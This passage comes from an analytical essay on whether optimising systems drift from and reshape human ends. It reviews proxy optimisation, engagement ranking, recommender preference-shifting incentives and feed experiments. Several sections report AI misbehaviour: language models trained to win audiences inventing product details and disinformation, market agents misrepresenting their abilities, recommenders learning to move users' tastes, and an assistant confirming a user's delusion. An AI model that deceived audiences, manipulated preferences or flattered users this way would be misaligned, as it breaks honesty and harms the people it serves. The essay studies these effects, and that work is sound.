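The theorem also doesn't apply if optimisation stops early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for limiting optimisation, and relates the problem to that of an employer who can't observe everything an employee does. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that such an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than a bonus for the one task she can measure, since the bonus would draw effort away from the others. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues optimised language models' answers against a proxy for quality and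 scored the results with a separate model that stood in for the true standard. As they optimised harder, the separate model's score generally rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, much as in the table.

Finally, people can revise the objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person replaces the robot's objective at regular intervals. They prove that she can keep improving her situation as long as some features of the world matter more to her than others. Each new objective must include the features she currently cares about most, and the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than she can respond, or stop her from stepping in. If the robot can also leave the features outside its objective unchanged, the process can lead to the best possible state.

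YouTube revises its objectives in roughly this way. For example, it moved from clicks to watch time and then to predicted ratings. But the persistence premise rules out such revision, since it holds that competition and dependence keep systems running despite objections. The theorem therefore can't support the claim about displaced ends without that premise. If people can still change the objective in time, they can repair a gap between what it measures and what they value.

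### What Twitter ranked and what its users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether measured objectives had drifted from human ends on Twitter, now called X. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting about ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. Through each user's browser, they collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

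Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed a bell-shaped curve, a user comparing one political tweet from each list would prefer the recent one about 55 times in 100. Users also judged that authors expressed much more anger in the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking. The difference was 0.75 standard deviations, so the ranked tweet would be the angrier one about 70 times in 100.

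This only partly supports the premise. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, and users said they wanted slightly more of what it showed them. For political tweets, however, the ranking matched users' stated wishes less well than simply showing the latest tweets. The study covers only one moment, so it can't show whether this gap widened as the company kept optimising. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

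Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new lists were less angry and partisan, but mainly because they dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that ranked tweets this way might therefore serve each user better but give them a more one-sided picture of politics. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the attacks became much rarer and users saw no more of their own side than before. Since the pool held only about twenty tweets per person, it isn't clear how either method would work on a whole platform.

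Later work partly confirms these results. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults had arranged according to their stated preferences with one that maximised engagement. The engagement feed differed more from the participants' feeds than from a random one, and the news at the top of it was less trustworthy. But the participants' feeds were about as politically diverse as the engagement feed, which counts against the worry that people would choose one-sided news.

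Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to either the platform's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks, in an experiment described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). The platform's feed favoured conservative content, and favoured political activists over traditional news outlets. In the paper's model, a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average, but increase them in about a third of months. Ranking by engagement may therefore not always increase engagement itself.

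Stated preferences are also measurements, and they depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent. Among participants who specified their feeds by hand in a structured format, 33 per cent preferred their own feed and 28 per cent the baseline. Stated preferences may therefore be a better guide than engagement, but only if someone elicits them carefully.

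### Apps that users would pay to switch off

An economist might still trust behaviour more than stated wishes, because people can state a wish without giving anything up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, addressed this objection by offering real money to American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. A computer would then make an offer, and a student whose price was below it would receive the full offer, so nobody gained by overstating their price. The average price was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the revealed-preference argument, these users clearly benefit from the apps.

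The researchers then asked about a larger study, which would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Students could choose to have all the participants, including themselves, deactivate the app. Now the average TikTok user was willing to *pay* $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something.

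The two answers are consistent because they compare different situations. Let u(1) be what using the app is worth when others use it, u(0) what staying off it is worth when others use it, and set the value of a world without it at zero. Then

price for leaving alone = u(1) − u(0)

value of the app's existence = u(1)

For TikTok, u(1) is −$24 and the price for being the only one to leave is $55, so u(0) is −$79. The average user loses a little by being on TikTok and would lose much more by being the only one off it. When the researchers asked students why they still used the apps, the most common reason was fear of missing out. They also ran the experiment with map apps, where being the only person without one has little social effect, and students wanted to keep those even if everyone else lost them too.

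The averages may not hold for all students. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Deactivating an app at one university also leaves it in use elsewhere, so Bursztyn and colleagues think students' dislike may be greater than they measured.

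The experiment shows that usage can be high while the value is negative, but it doesn't show that optimisation caused the gap. A fashion for expensive trainers could trap teenagers in the same way without any company testing anything. Still, a company can raise usage by making its app $10 better or by making it $10 worse to be without the app, and its figures will look the same either way. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this gives producers a reason to make life harder for non-users. They mention the green bubbles that mark messages from other brands of phone on an iPhone, which may raise demand for iPhones without making them better.

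### Language models trained to win audiences

To find evidence that optimisation itself creates a gap between measured objectives and human ends, researchers need to observe a system before and after it is optimised. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to sell products, win votes and attract readers on social media.

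In each task, a model wrote two messages based on the same source, such as a description of an electronic product. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. A separate language model checked the messages for misrepresentation and other harms, and people confirmed that its checks were accurate.

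The trained models usually beat the versions from before training, and harmful behaviour became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. One model invented the detail that a watch had a silicone case. Another raised the death toll in a report of a bombing from 78 to 80. People who read pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so the persuasive gain wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

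The paper's abstract makes the results sound more uniform than they are. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The first is a win rate 6.3 points above an even split, and the run that produced it increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The increases in misrepresentation are also relative to low starting rates, with the 14 per cent rise taking it from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of messages.

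| Training with audience reasons | Win rate above 50% | Harmful messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales misrepresentation | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, social media disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media disinformation | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Llama became better at attracting readers and less likely to mislead them. Winning an audience therefore doesn't always require deception, although training models to do so often made them more deceptive in this experiment. Despite the paper's title, the experiment is better evidence about proxies than about competition, because the model learned from the audience's choice between two of its own messages. A monopolist who trained a model on customer approval might get the same result.

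Related studies have found similar behaviour without any retraining. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. All of these markets were artificial, and their buyers had limited means of punishing a liar. A real customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. The harm should therefore be greatest where buyers can't check what they are told, as is often true of political claims.

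### Better measures of flourishing

If objectives drift from human ends because they measure too little, broader measures might help. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose that companies and governments judge AI by whether it improves people's lives, measured along six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. To calculate what they call "Return on Flourishing", they would compare what happened with what would have happened without the system, then weigh the improvement against the resources and risks involved.

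Ruan and colleagues also want rules to stop gains in one dimension from hiding losses in another. Suppose a scheduling system raises the pay of 90 workers and leaves the other 10 on night shifts, where they hardly see their families. The system might look successful on average, but a rule against serious losses for any group would block it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the scheme in the field, and that the public would need a say in the weights. They call flourishing a "governing objective function" for AI, but elsewhere say that their measure isn't a ready-made reward for an AI system to maximise.

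The ten-unit example gives this approach some support, since even a badly weighted measure of substance prevented nearly all the loss. But the example assumed that makers could raise the measure only by providing substance. Suppose the platform measures substance with star ratings, and one unit of effort spent begging for five stars raises the measure as much as three units spent on substance. Makers who maximise the new measure will put 2.5 units into hooks, 7.5 into begging and none into substance. The value to viewers falls to 1.58, half of what it was when the platform measured hooks alone. A broader measure helps only if faking a high score is harder than providing what the measure is meant to track, and answers to questions about meaning or relationships may be quite easy to influence.

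### Ends that may not be targets

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026), an anthropological critic of AI research, questions the assumption that values become suitable targets for optimisation once someone has defined them precisely enough. She thinks the mistake goes deeper than the choice of measure, because values arise from what people do together and lose their meaning outside that setting. In her example of Balinese cockfights, a man may bet a large part of his yearly income on a bird that will probably lose. A program that learned his values from his bets would wrongly classify him as foolish, because he is betting to show loyalty to his allies and protect his standing.

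She also retells James Scott's history of German forestry. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared the undergrowth, and timber production rose. It became clear only generations later, when the forests were already dying, that the missing plants, insects and leaf litter had kept the soil healthy.

Both examples are good warnings, but neither shows that values can't be targets at all. A supporter of better measures could accept both. The foresters measured timber and ignored soil, which is the kind of incomplete objective Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The man's bets are poor evidence of what he values, and interviewing him would provide better evidence.

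For ends like friendship, pursuing a score can remove the thing the score was meant to track. The philosopher Michael Stocker gave an example in 1976. A hospital patient is delighted that a friend has come to see him, until he realises that the friend came only because he thought it was his duty. It would be no better if the friend had come because he calculated that the visit would produce the most well-being. The patient wanted him to come for *his* sake, and a better calculation would not give him that.

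This argument applies to the friends themselves. A town that builds benches, runs a late-night bus and counts how many residents are lonely may make friendships easier without pretending to be anyone's friend. Optimising the conditions for an end is often harmless, even when optimising the end itself would spoil it. This distinction is harder to maintain when a machine takes part in the relationship, as a chatbot does when its maker trains it to raise a user's score for feeling loved.

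Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, looks for a way to help people flourish without reducing flourishing to a single number. He builds a small simulated world in which an agent has a hierarchy of needs, from shelter through belonging to creative achievement. In one version, the places that attract the agent most also satisfy its needs fastest. In another, he adds places that look like attractive sources of belonging but satisfy that need slowly, so the agent tends to linger there while its higher needs go unmet. This illustrates how something could engage people without helping them flourish, though the result follows from how he designed the world. He proposes that machines should support the growth people choose for themselves and respect their autonomy. Engineers would still need some form of measurement to judge whether a machine was doing this.

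The two sides' views are closer than their slogans. Schmer-Galunder asks for more suitable metrics, including ones for the conditions of long-term flourishing, and Ruan and colleagues don't want a machine to maximise their metrics unsupervised. In practice, they disagree about how strongly to optimise for a measure. The town council could survey its passengers every year and use the answers to question the bus company, or it could tie the drivers' pay to the survey. Tying pay to the survey would change the drivers' behaviour faster, but would also give them a reason to ask passengers for good marks.

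## Whether optimising systems change what people want

Bus drivers whose pay depends on passengers' ratings would earn more by giving better service, but also if passengers came to expect less. The claim's third premise is that optimising systems cause this kind of preference shift, in which a system changes what the people it serves want. The fifth premise, that the result is a loss, needs separate evidence, because people's wants often change for the better.

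### Why changing people can pay

Suppose a video platform can show a viewer either of two kinds of clip. She will watch repair tutorials for 10 minutes a day for as long as the platform offers them. She watches clips of celebrities quarrelling for only 6 minutes on the first day, but she gradually gets a taste for them, and her viewing rises by a minute a day until it reaches 20. Over the first n days, up to the fifteenth, her total viewing in minutes is

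tutorials: 10n

quarrels: 6n + n(n − 1)/2

Total viewing of tutorials and quarrels is equal after nine days. Tutorials lead by 70 minutes to 63 in a one-week test, but quarrels lead by 175 to 140 in a two-week test. A system that maximises today's viewing will therefore show tutorials, while one that maximises the month's will show quarrels. The second system only has to learn that quarrels bring more viewing in the end, so it can change the viewer's tastes without having a concept of taste or being instructed to change them. Its objective also gives no weight to the change itself, since a minute watched with her new tastes counts the same as one watched with her old ones.

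In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a similar incentive for a recommender whose owners judge it by how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. The articles it shows people may change what they like, but its score can also rise if the users it predicts badly leave. A site that publishes inflammatory articles, for example, may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Its audience then has more extreme tastes, although no reader has changed her mind. Anyone who compared the site's readers in two years could mistake this for a change in individual readers' preferences, so a good test has to follow the same people.

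### Rewarding only immediate results

Engineers might try to remove the incentive by rewarding the system only for immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a simple guessing task.

In each round, the system predicts two numbers drawn from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so within a single round its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero and therefore easy to predict. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A system that always predicts zero has an average penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A system that always predicts zero for the first number and slightly over 0.5 for the second has an average penalty of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25.

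Systems that trained on one round at a time almost always learned to guess zero, because a guess above 0.5 reduces accuracy immediately and helps only in later rounds. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to guess above 0.5 had easier rounds afterwards, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, this procedure often produced learners that gave up immediate accuracy for easier rounds later, even though each learner was still trained on only one round at a time.

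Real platforms select ranking models in a similar way. A company might train its model on today's clicks but keep whichever version did best in a test lasting several weeks. If some versions change users' tastes in profitable ways, the company could choose one of them without anyone intending or noticing the change.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article always increases the reader's interest in its topic, and readers return more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. They emphasise that they built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. They also tried moving the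 learners between groups of users, so that none could benefit from users it had changed. This worked in the guessing task but not in the news simulation.

### Recommenders that move tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that aims at long-term engagement directly. Their model treats a taste and a video as directions, like compass bearings, and the engagement a user gets from a video is

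engagement = u · x

where u is her taste and x is the video. If both have length 1, this equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes started around 130 degrees. They designed the users to behave more predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Their tastes were easier to move because the users gradually adopted tastes that suited the videos they expected to see.

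Carroll and colleagues then compared a short-sighted recommender with a long-sighted one. They also trained a long-sighted version with a broader objective, which included the videos' value according to users' current tastes, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives each recommender's average total per user on all three measures.

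| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, broader objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-sighted recommender scored highest when judged by users' current tastes, which are all that an engagement figure would measure, but its videos were worth roughly nothing when judged by the tastes users started with. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

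The broader objective mostly prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30 per cent, and few companies would willingly accept that.

These early simulations show that the incentive can exist and that systems trained by ordinary methods can learn to act on it, but not that any recommender in use has done so. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which changing users would increase the system's reward, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. By then YouTube and Meta had already published work on training recommenders with reinforcement learning, so the concern was not far-fetched. Later field experiments have measured whether feeds change the people who use them, but not whether a recommender changes people because doing so increases its reward.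 Outsiders could hardly find that out without access to the recommender's training.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, researchers at Meta worked with independent academics on several experiments (Garcia, 2023, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) describes one that lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. Some participants kept the usual feed, and the others saw posts in chronological order.

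People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But Guess and colleagues detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. A related Facebook experiment with about 23,000 participants cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third, and another removed reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

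These large studies count against the idea that feeds were steadily remaking people's politics, but they have two limitations. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual algorithm around the election, so the participants who kept the usual feed may have had an unusually mild version of it. The participants had also used algorithmic feeds for years. If those feeds had already changed them, three months without one might not change them back.

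### Hostile posts on X

Putting a whole feed in chronological order changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) focused on one kind of post. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices.

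Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added about 11 a day for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The day after the week ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8). Northeastern University's summary of the version *Science* published in 2025 also gives changes of about 2 degrees each way.

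Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than the experiment can establish. If the feeds shifted feelings by another 2.5 degrees every week, they would use up the whole scale in forty weeks, so the effects must level off or fade at some point. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while using the feeds with extra hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

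The experiment is good evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, and that they may not notice. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. But the researchers chose how to reorder the feed, and they found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, so X would have gained little, at least over one week, by making its users more hostile.

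### Does the effect of X's algorithm last?

The seven-week experiment on X mentioned in the previous section tested the platform's own algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports its effects on 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Random assignment covered both groups, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

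Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. If these views follow a bell-shaped curve, a random person who switched would be more conservative than a random person who didn't about 53 times in 100. For example, 41 per cent of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the other one.

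Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these views. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's influence lasts. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that people who turn the algorithm off keep the accounts it led them to follow, and posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed. Among people who had just started using the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The same mechanism could explain why the 2020 experiments, which only took algorithms away, found no effect.

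Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two different groups of people, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same group. Those who had already been using the algorithm may have been less open to its influence all along, in which case switching it off had nothing to undo. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics made little difference to the results, but the researchers accept that they can't rule out differences in personality. Seven weeks may also have been too short for people to change back.

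Even if the effect lasts, people's ends may not have changed. Someone who moves crime up her list of political priorities may want safety as much as before but think it is in more danger. To find a change in final ends, researchers would have to ask what people want safety or lower prices *for*, and whether those answers had changed.

The results still support part of the third premise. A list of followed accounts is one of the main ways users tell a platform what they want, and the algorithm altered that list. The chronological feed in this experiment therefore reflected some of the algorithm's influence, although researchers often treat such a feed as a record of people's own choices and use it as a baseline for judging algorithms.

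### Handing judgement to an AI assistant

A feed influences people mainly by choosing what they see, whereas an AI assistant can tell them what to think or write their messages for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of Claude doing this in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Other language models read and classified the conversations so that the researchers did not see the private text.

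Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her to rank jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really see it that way, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Asking for help or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't in itself count as disempowerment.

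Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe kind was the potential for distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirmed a user's delusion that he was being followed, and it appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential for handing over moral judgements or personal decisions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

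The rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a severe case rated as moderate would still be within one level.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no conversation in which someone's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted.

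They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had already adopted a distorted belief. The share was much lower when users had acted against their values, probably because many had come to regret it. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings alone might therefore encourage disempowering answers. However, in a test with 360 artificial prompts, the model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers, so the incentive in practice may be weaker than the ratings suggest.

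The study can't show whether anyone's values changed permanently, because it examined single conversations rather than following users over time. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may have changed. The method is also weakest in the cases that matter most to the third premise, where users have fully adopted the assistant's values. It detects distorted values mainly when users express regret, and these users wouldn't feel any.

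### Value capture

People's goals can change in a similar way without any learning system. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to base her decisions on that version instead.

One of his main examples, from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the ranking of American law schools published by *U.S. News & World Report*. Law schools used to have different aims. One might concentrate on research and another on giving a chance to students with poor test scores, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Once the ranking became popular, many simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. The magazine wanted to sell copies and inform its readers, and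 no machine was designed to change what applicants valued.

An applicant who chooses a higher-ranked school because law firms prefer its graduates is using the ranking as a means. She could still say what she wants her career for, so she may not be captured. She is captured if she stops asking that question and treats the rank as the answer. Such capture is close to Winner's reverse adaptation, though Nguyen puts more stress on how attractive a clear score can be to the person who adopts it.

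Nguyen argues that this is a loss even when the measure is a good one, because a ranking has to use the same standard for thousands of people and can't be adjusted to one person's life. Someone who works out her own idea of a good education can revise it when it makes her miserable, but she can't revise the magazine's formula. That seems right for someone who already had a considered view. It is less clear for an 18-year-old who had never thought about the matter and may begin to form a view only because a ranking gave her something to disagree with.

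### Three tests for a loss

A manufactured need feels real to the person who has it, as Winner's remark about the garage-door opener implies, so we can't use his sincerity to judge whether he has lost anything. Philosophers have proposed several other tests.

One test is whether the person endorses the desire on reflection. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it, and so doesn't identify with his craving. Many students in the TikTok experiment described in the previous section were in a milder version of this position, since they used the app every day and would have paid for it to disappear. The test's weakness is that people reflect with the values they have now, so if a system has changed those as well, they will approve of the result.

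John Christman proposed judging a desire by its history instead. In his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she been paying attention. Her reflection must also be free of influences that stop her from thinking clearly. This test covers the case that Frankfurt's misses, because the viewer who now loves quarrels might have objected if she had seen the platform's plan for the month. But it can also rule out changes that people are rightly glad of. A boy whose parents made him practise the piano may have resisted every lesson and still be grateful at 30.

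The remaining test comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if a person has unconsciously adjusted her wants to what she can get. He doesn't object to deliberately coming to terms with a limit. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options change. Suppose a woman who can't leave her village says she prefers it to the city, but later moves and comes to prefer the city. If she goes back to preferring the village whenever she has to return, she is merely adapting. If she still prefers the city after returning, she has probably learned from living in both.

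The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' model have adaptive preferences almost by definition, because they shift their tastes towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. Real cases are harder to classify, and tests for adaptive preferences often give conflicting results.

| Case | Endorsement on reflection | History of the desire | Adaptive preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer who has come to love quarrels | A loss if she wishes she didn't care about them | A loss if she would have objected to how the taste developed | A loss if she returns to tutorials once they are easy to find |
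| X user with more conservative priorities | No loss if she still agrees after checking what the new accounts say | Unclear, because she chose the accounts, but from a selection made by the algorithm | Unknown, because nobody has restored her old feed |
| Person who regrets sending a message the assistant wrote | A loss, but of control over an action, since he kept his values | A loss if the assistant pressed him into sending it | Doesn't apply, because his wants didn't adapt |
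| Applicant who adopts the law-school ranking | Often no loss, since prestige is easy to defend | A loss if she never noticed that she had stopped asking what she wanted | A loss if she would choose differently without the ranking |
| Man who wants a garage-door opener | No loss if he is happy to want it | A loss if he would have objected to the advertising | Doesn't apply, because his options grew |

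The X experiment shows how easy it is to misuse Elster's test. People who switched the algorithm off still followed the accounts they had followed while using it, so they never got their old options back. The fact that their views didn't reverse therefore doesn't show that they had learned something. A fair test would restore the feed they had before they first used the algorithm.

### Telling loss from growth

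These tests should not count every change in a person's tastes as a loss. A viewer who discovers mathematics through a recommended video has also moved away from her earlier tastes, and a recommender designed to preserve them would have steered her away from it. Carroll and colleagues recognise this problem and say that they don't want a system that keeps people the same. Their other standard, the tastes people would develop with random recommendations, allows for change. But a random feed would mostly show people things that others had made to attract attention, so the tastes it produced would hardly be free of influence.

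Researchers might do better to ask people twice. Before an experiment, they could ask which changes in themselves people would welcome or want to avoid. Afterwards, they could explain exactly what the system had done and ask again. It is reasonable to call a change growth if someone welcomes it both times, and a loss if she objects both times. If she welcomed the idea beforehand but regrets the change afterwards, her later judgement usually deserves more weight, because she knows what the change is like.

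The difficult case is someone who would have objected to a change in what she wants but approves of it afterwards. Successful manipulation fits this description, but so does a religious conversion, or an unhappy piano pupil who grows up to love music. Her views before and after can't settle whether she was manipulated. Someone has to judge whether the process gave her reasons she could examine or depended on hiding them from her, and whether her life is better in ways that don't depend on her approval, such as her health and friendships.

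As the bus example showed, a loss is harder to prove once people have adapted. The students who want TikTok to disappear and the users who regret their messages provide good evidence of loss, but they don't support the third premise, because they still have the purposes that the system frustrated. The studies of feeds and assistants can't show a loss among people who have adapted, because the researchers didn't ask participants beforehand what kind of person they would be sorry to become.

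## Whether societies can redirect systems they depend on

Many of the students who would pay to be rid of TikTok still open it every day. The claim's fourth premise, that competition and dependence keep systems running despite objections, is meant to explain such cases. But at least three different obstacles can keep a system in place, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose a town wants to stop judging its bus company by punctuality. It may be unable to stop alone, because it competes with other towns for a grant that depends on the punctuality figures. Stopping may be too disruptive, because the contracts, timetables and drivers' pay all refer to the figure, and rewriting them would leave the town without a reliable service for a year. Or the people who object may have lost their leverage. Passengers could once deprive the company of fares by refusing to travel, but if the grant now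 covers all its costs, the company can keep running punctual buses without them.

If people won't stop using a system on their own but would agree to stop together, the obstacle is probably coordination. Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern among TikTok users. If people refuse even a joint stop, the obstacle is more likely what they would lose, which researchers can estimate from what happens during a breakdown or a strike. A loss of public leverage over the system is harder to observe. The best evidence would be a change that people wanted and could withstand, and that some authority could impose, but that votes, strikes and boycotts no longer brought about.

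A company that blames its rivals for its conduct may simply prefer the profit, so its own explanation is weak evidence. Its response to a rule that binds all the competitors helps show which motive is real, because it has a reason to welcome the rule if competition is forcing its hand and to oppose it if it wants the profit.

### Four attempts at restraint

In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas examines the usual tests for a properly "technological" civilisation, including monuments, resilience and closeness to the industrial revolution, and argues that none gives a defensible way to separate such civilisations from others. If that is right, Japan's treatment of guns is worth considering, even though people often dismiss older societies as irrelevant to modern technology.

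Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese firearms in the 1540s, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. After the Tokugawa family defeated its rivals in the early seventeenth century, it confined gun-making to a few licensed workshops and ordered little from them, though historians disagree about how deliberate this policy was. Farmers still used guns to protect their crops, but Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. One government controlled the country, and no foreign power threatened it until American warships arrived in the 1850s.

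In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. The next year, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions, which the US government then required of the researchers it funded. It later relaxed the rules as the experiments began to look less dangerous. The pause delayed these scientists' work by some months, and most of them depended on a few public funders who could enforce an agreement.

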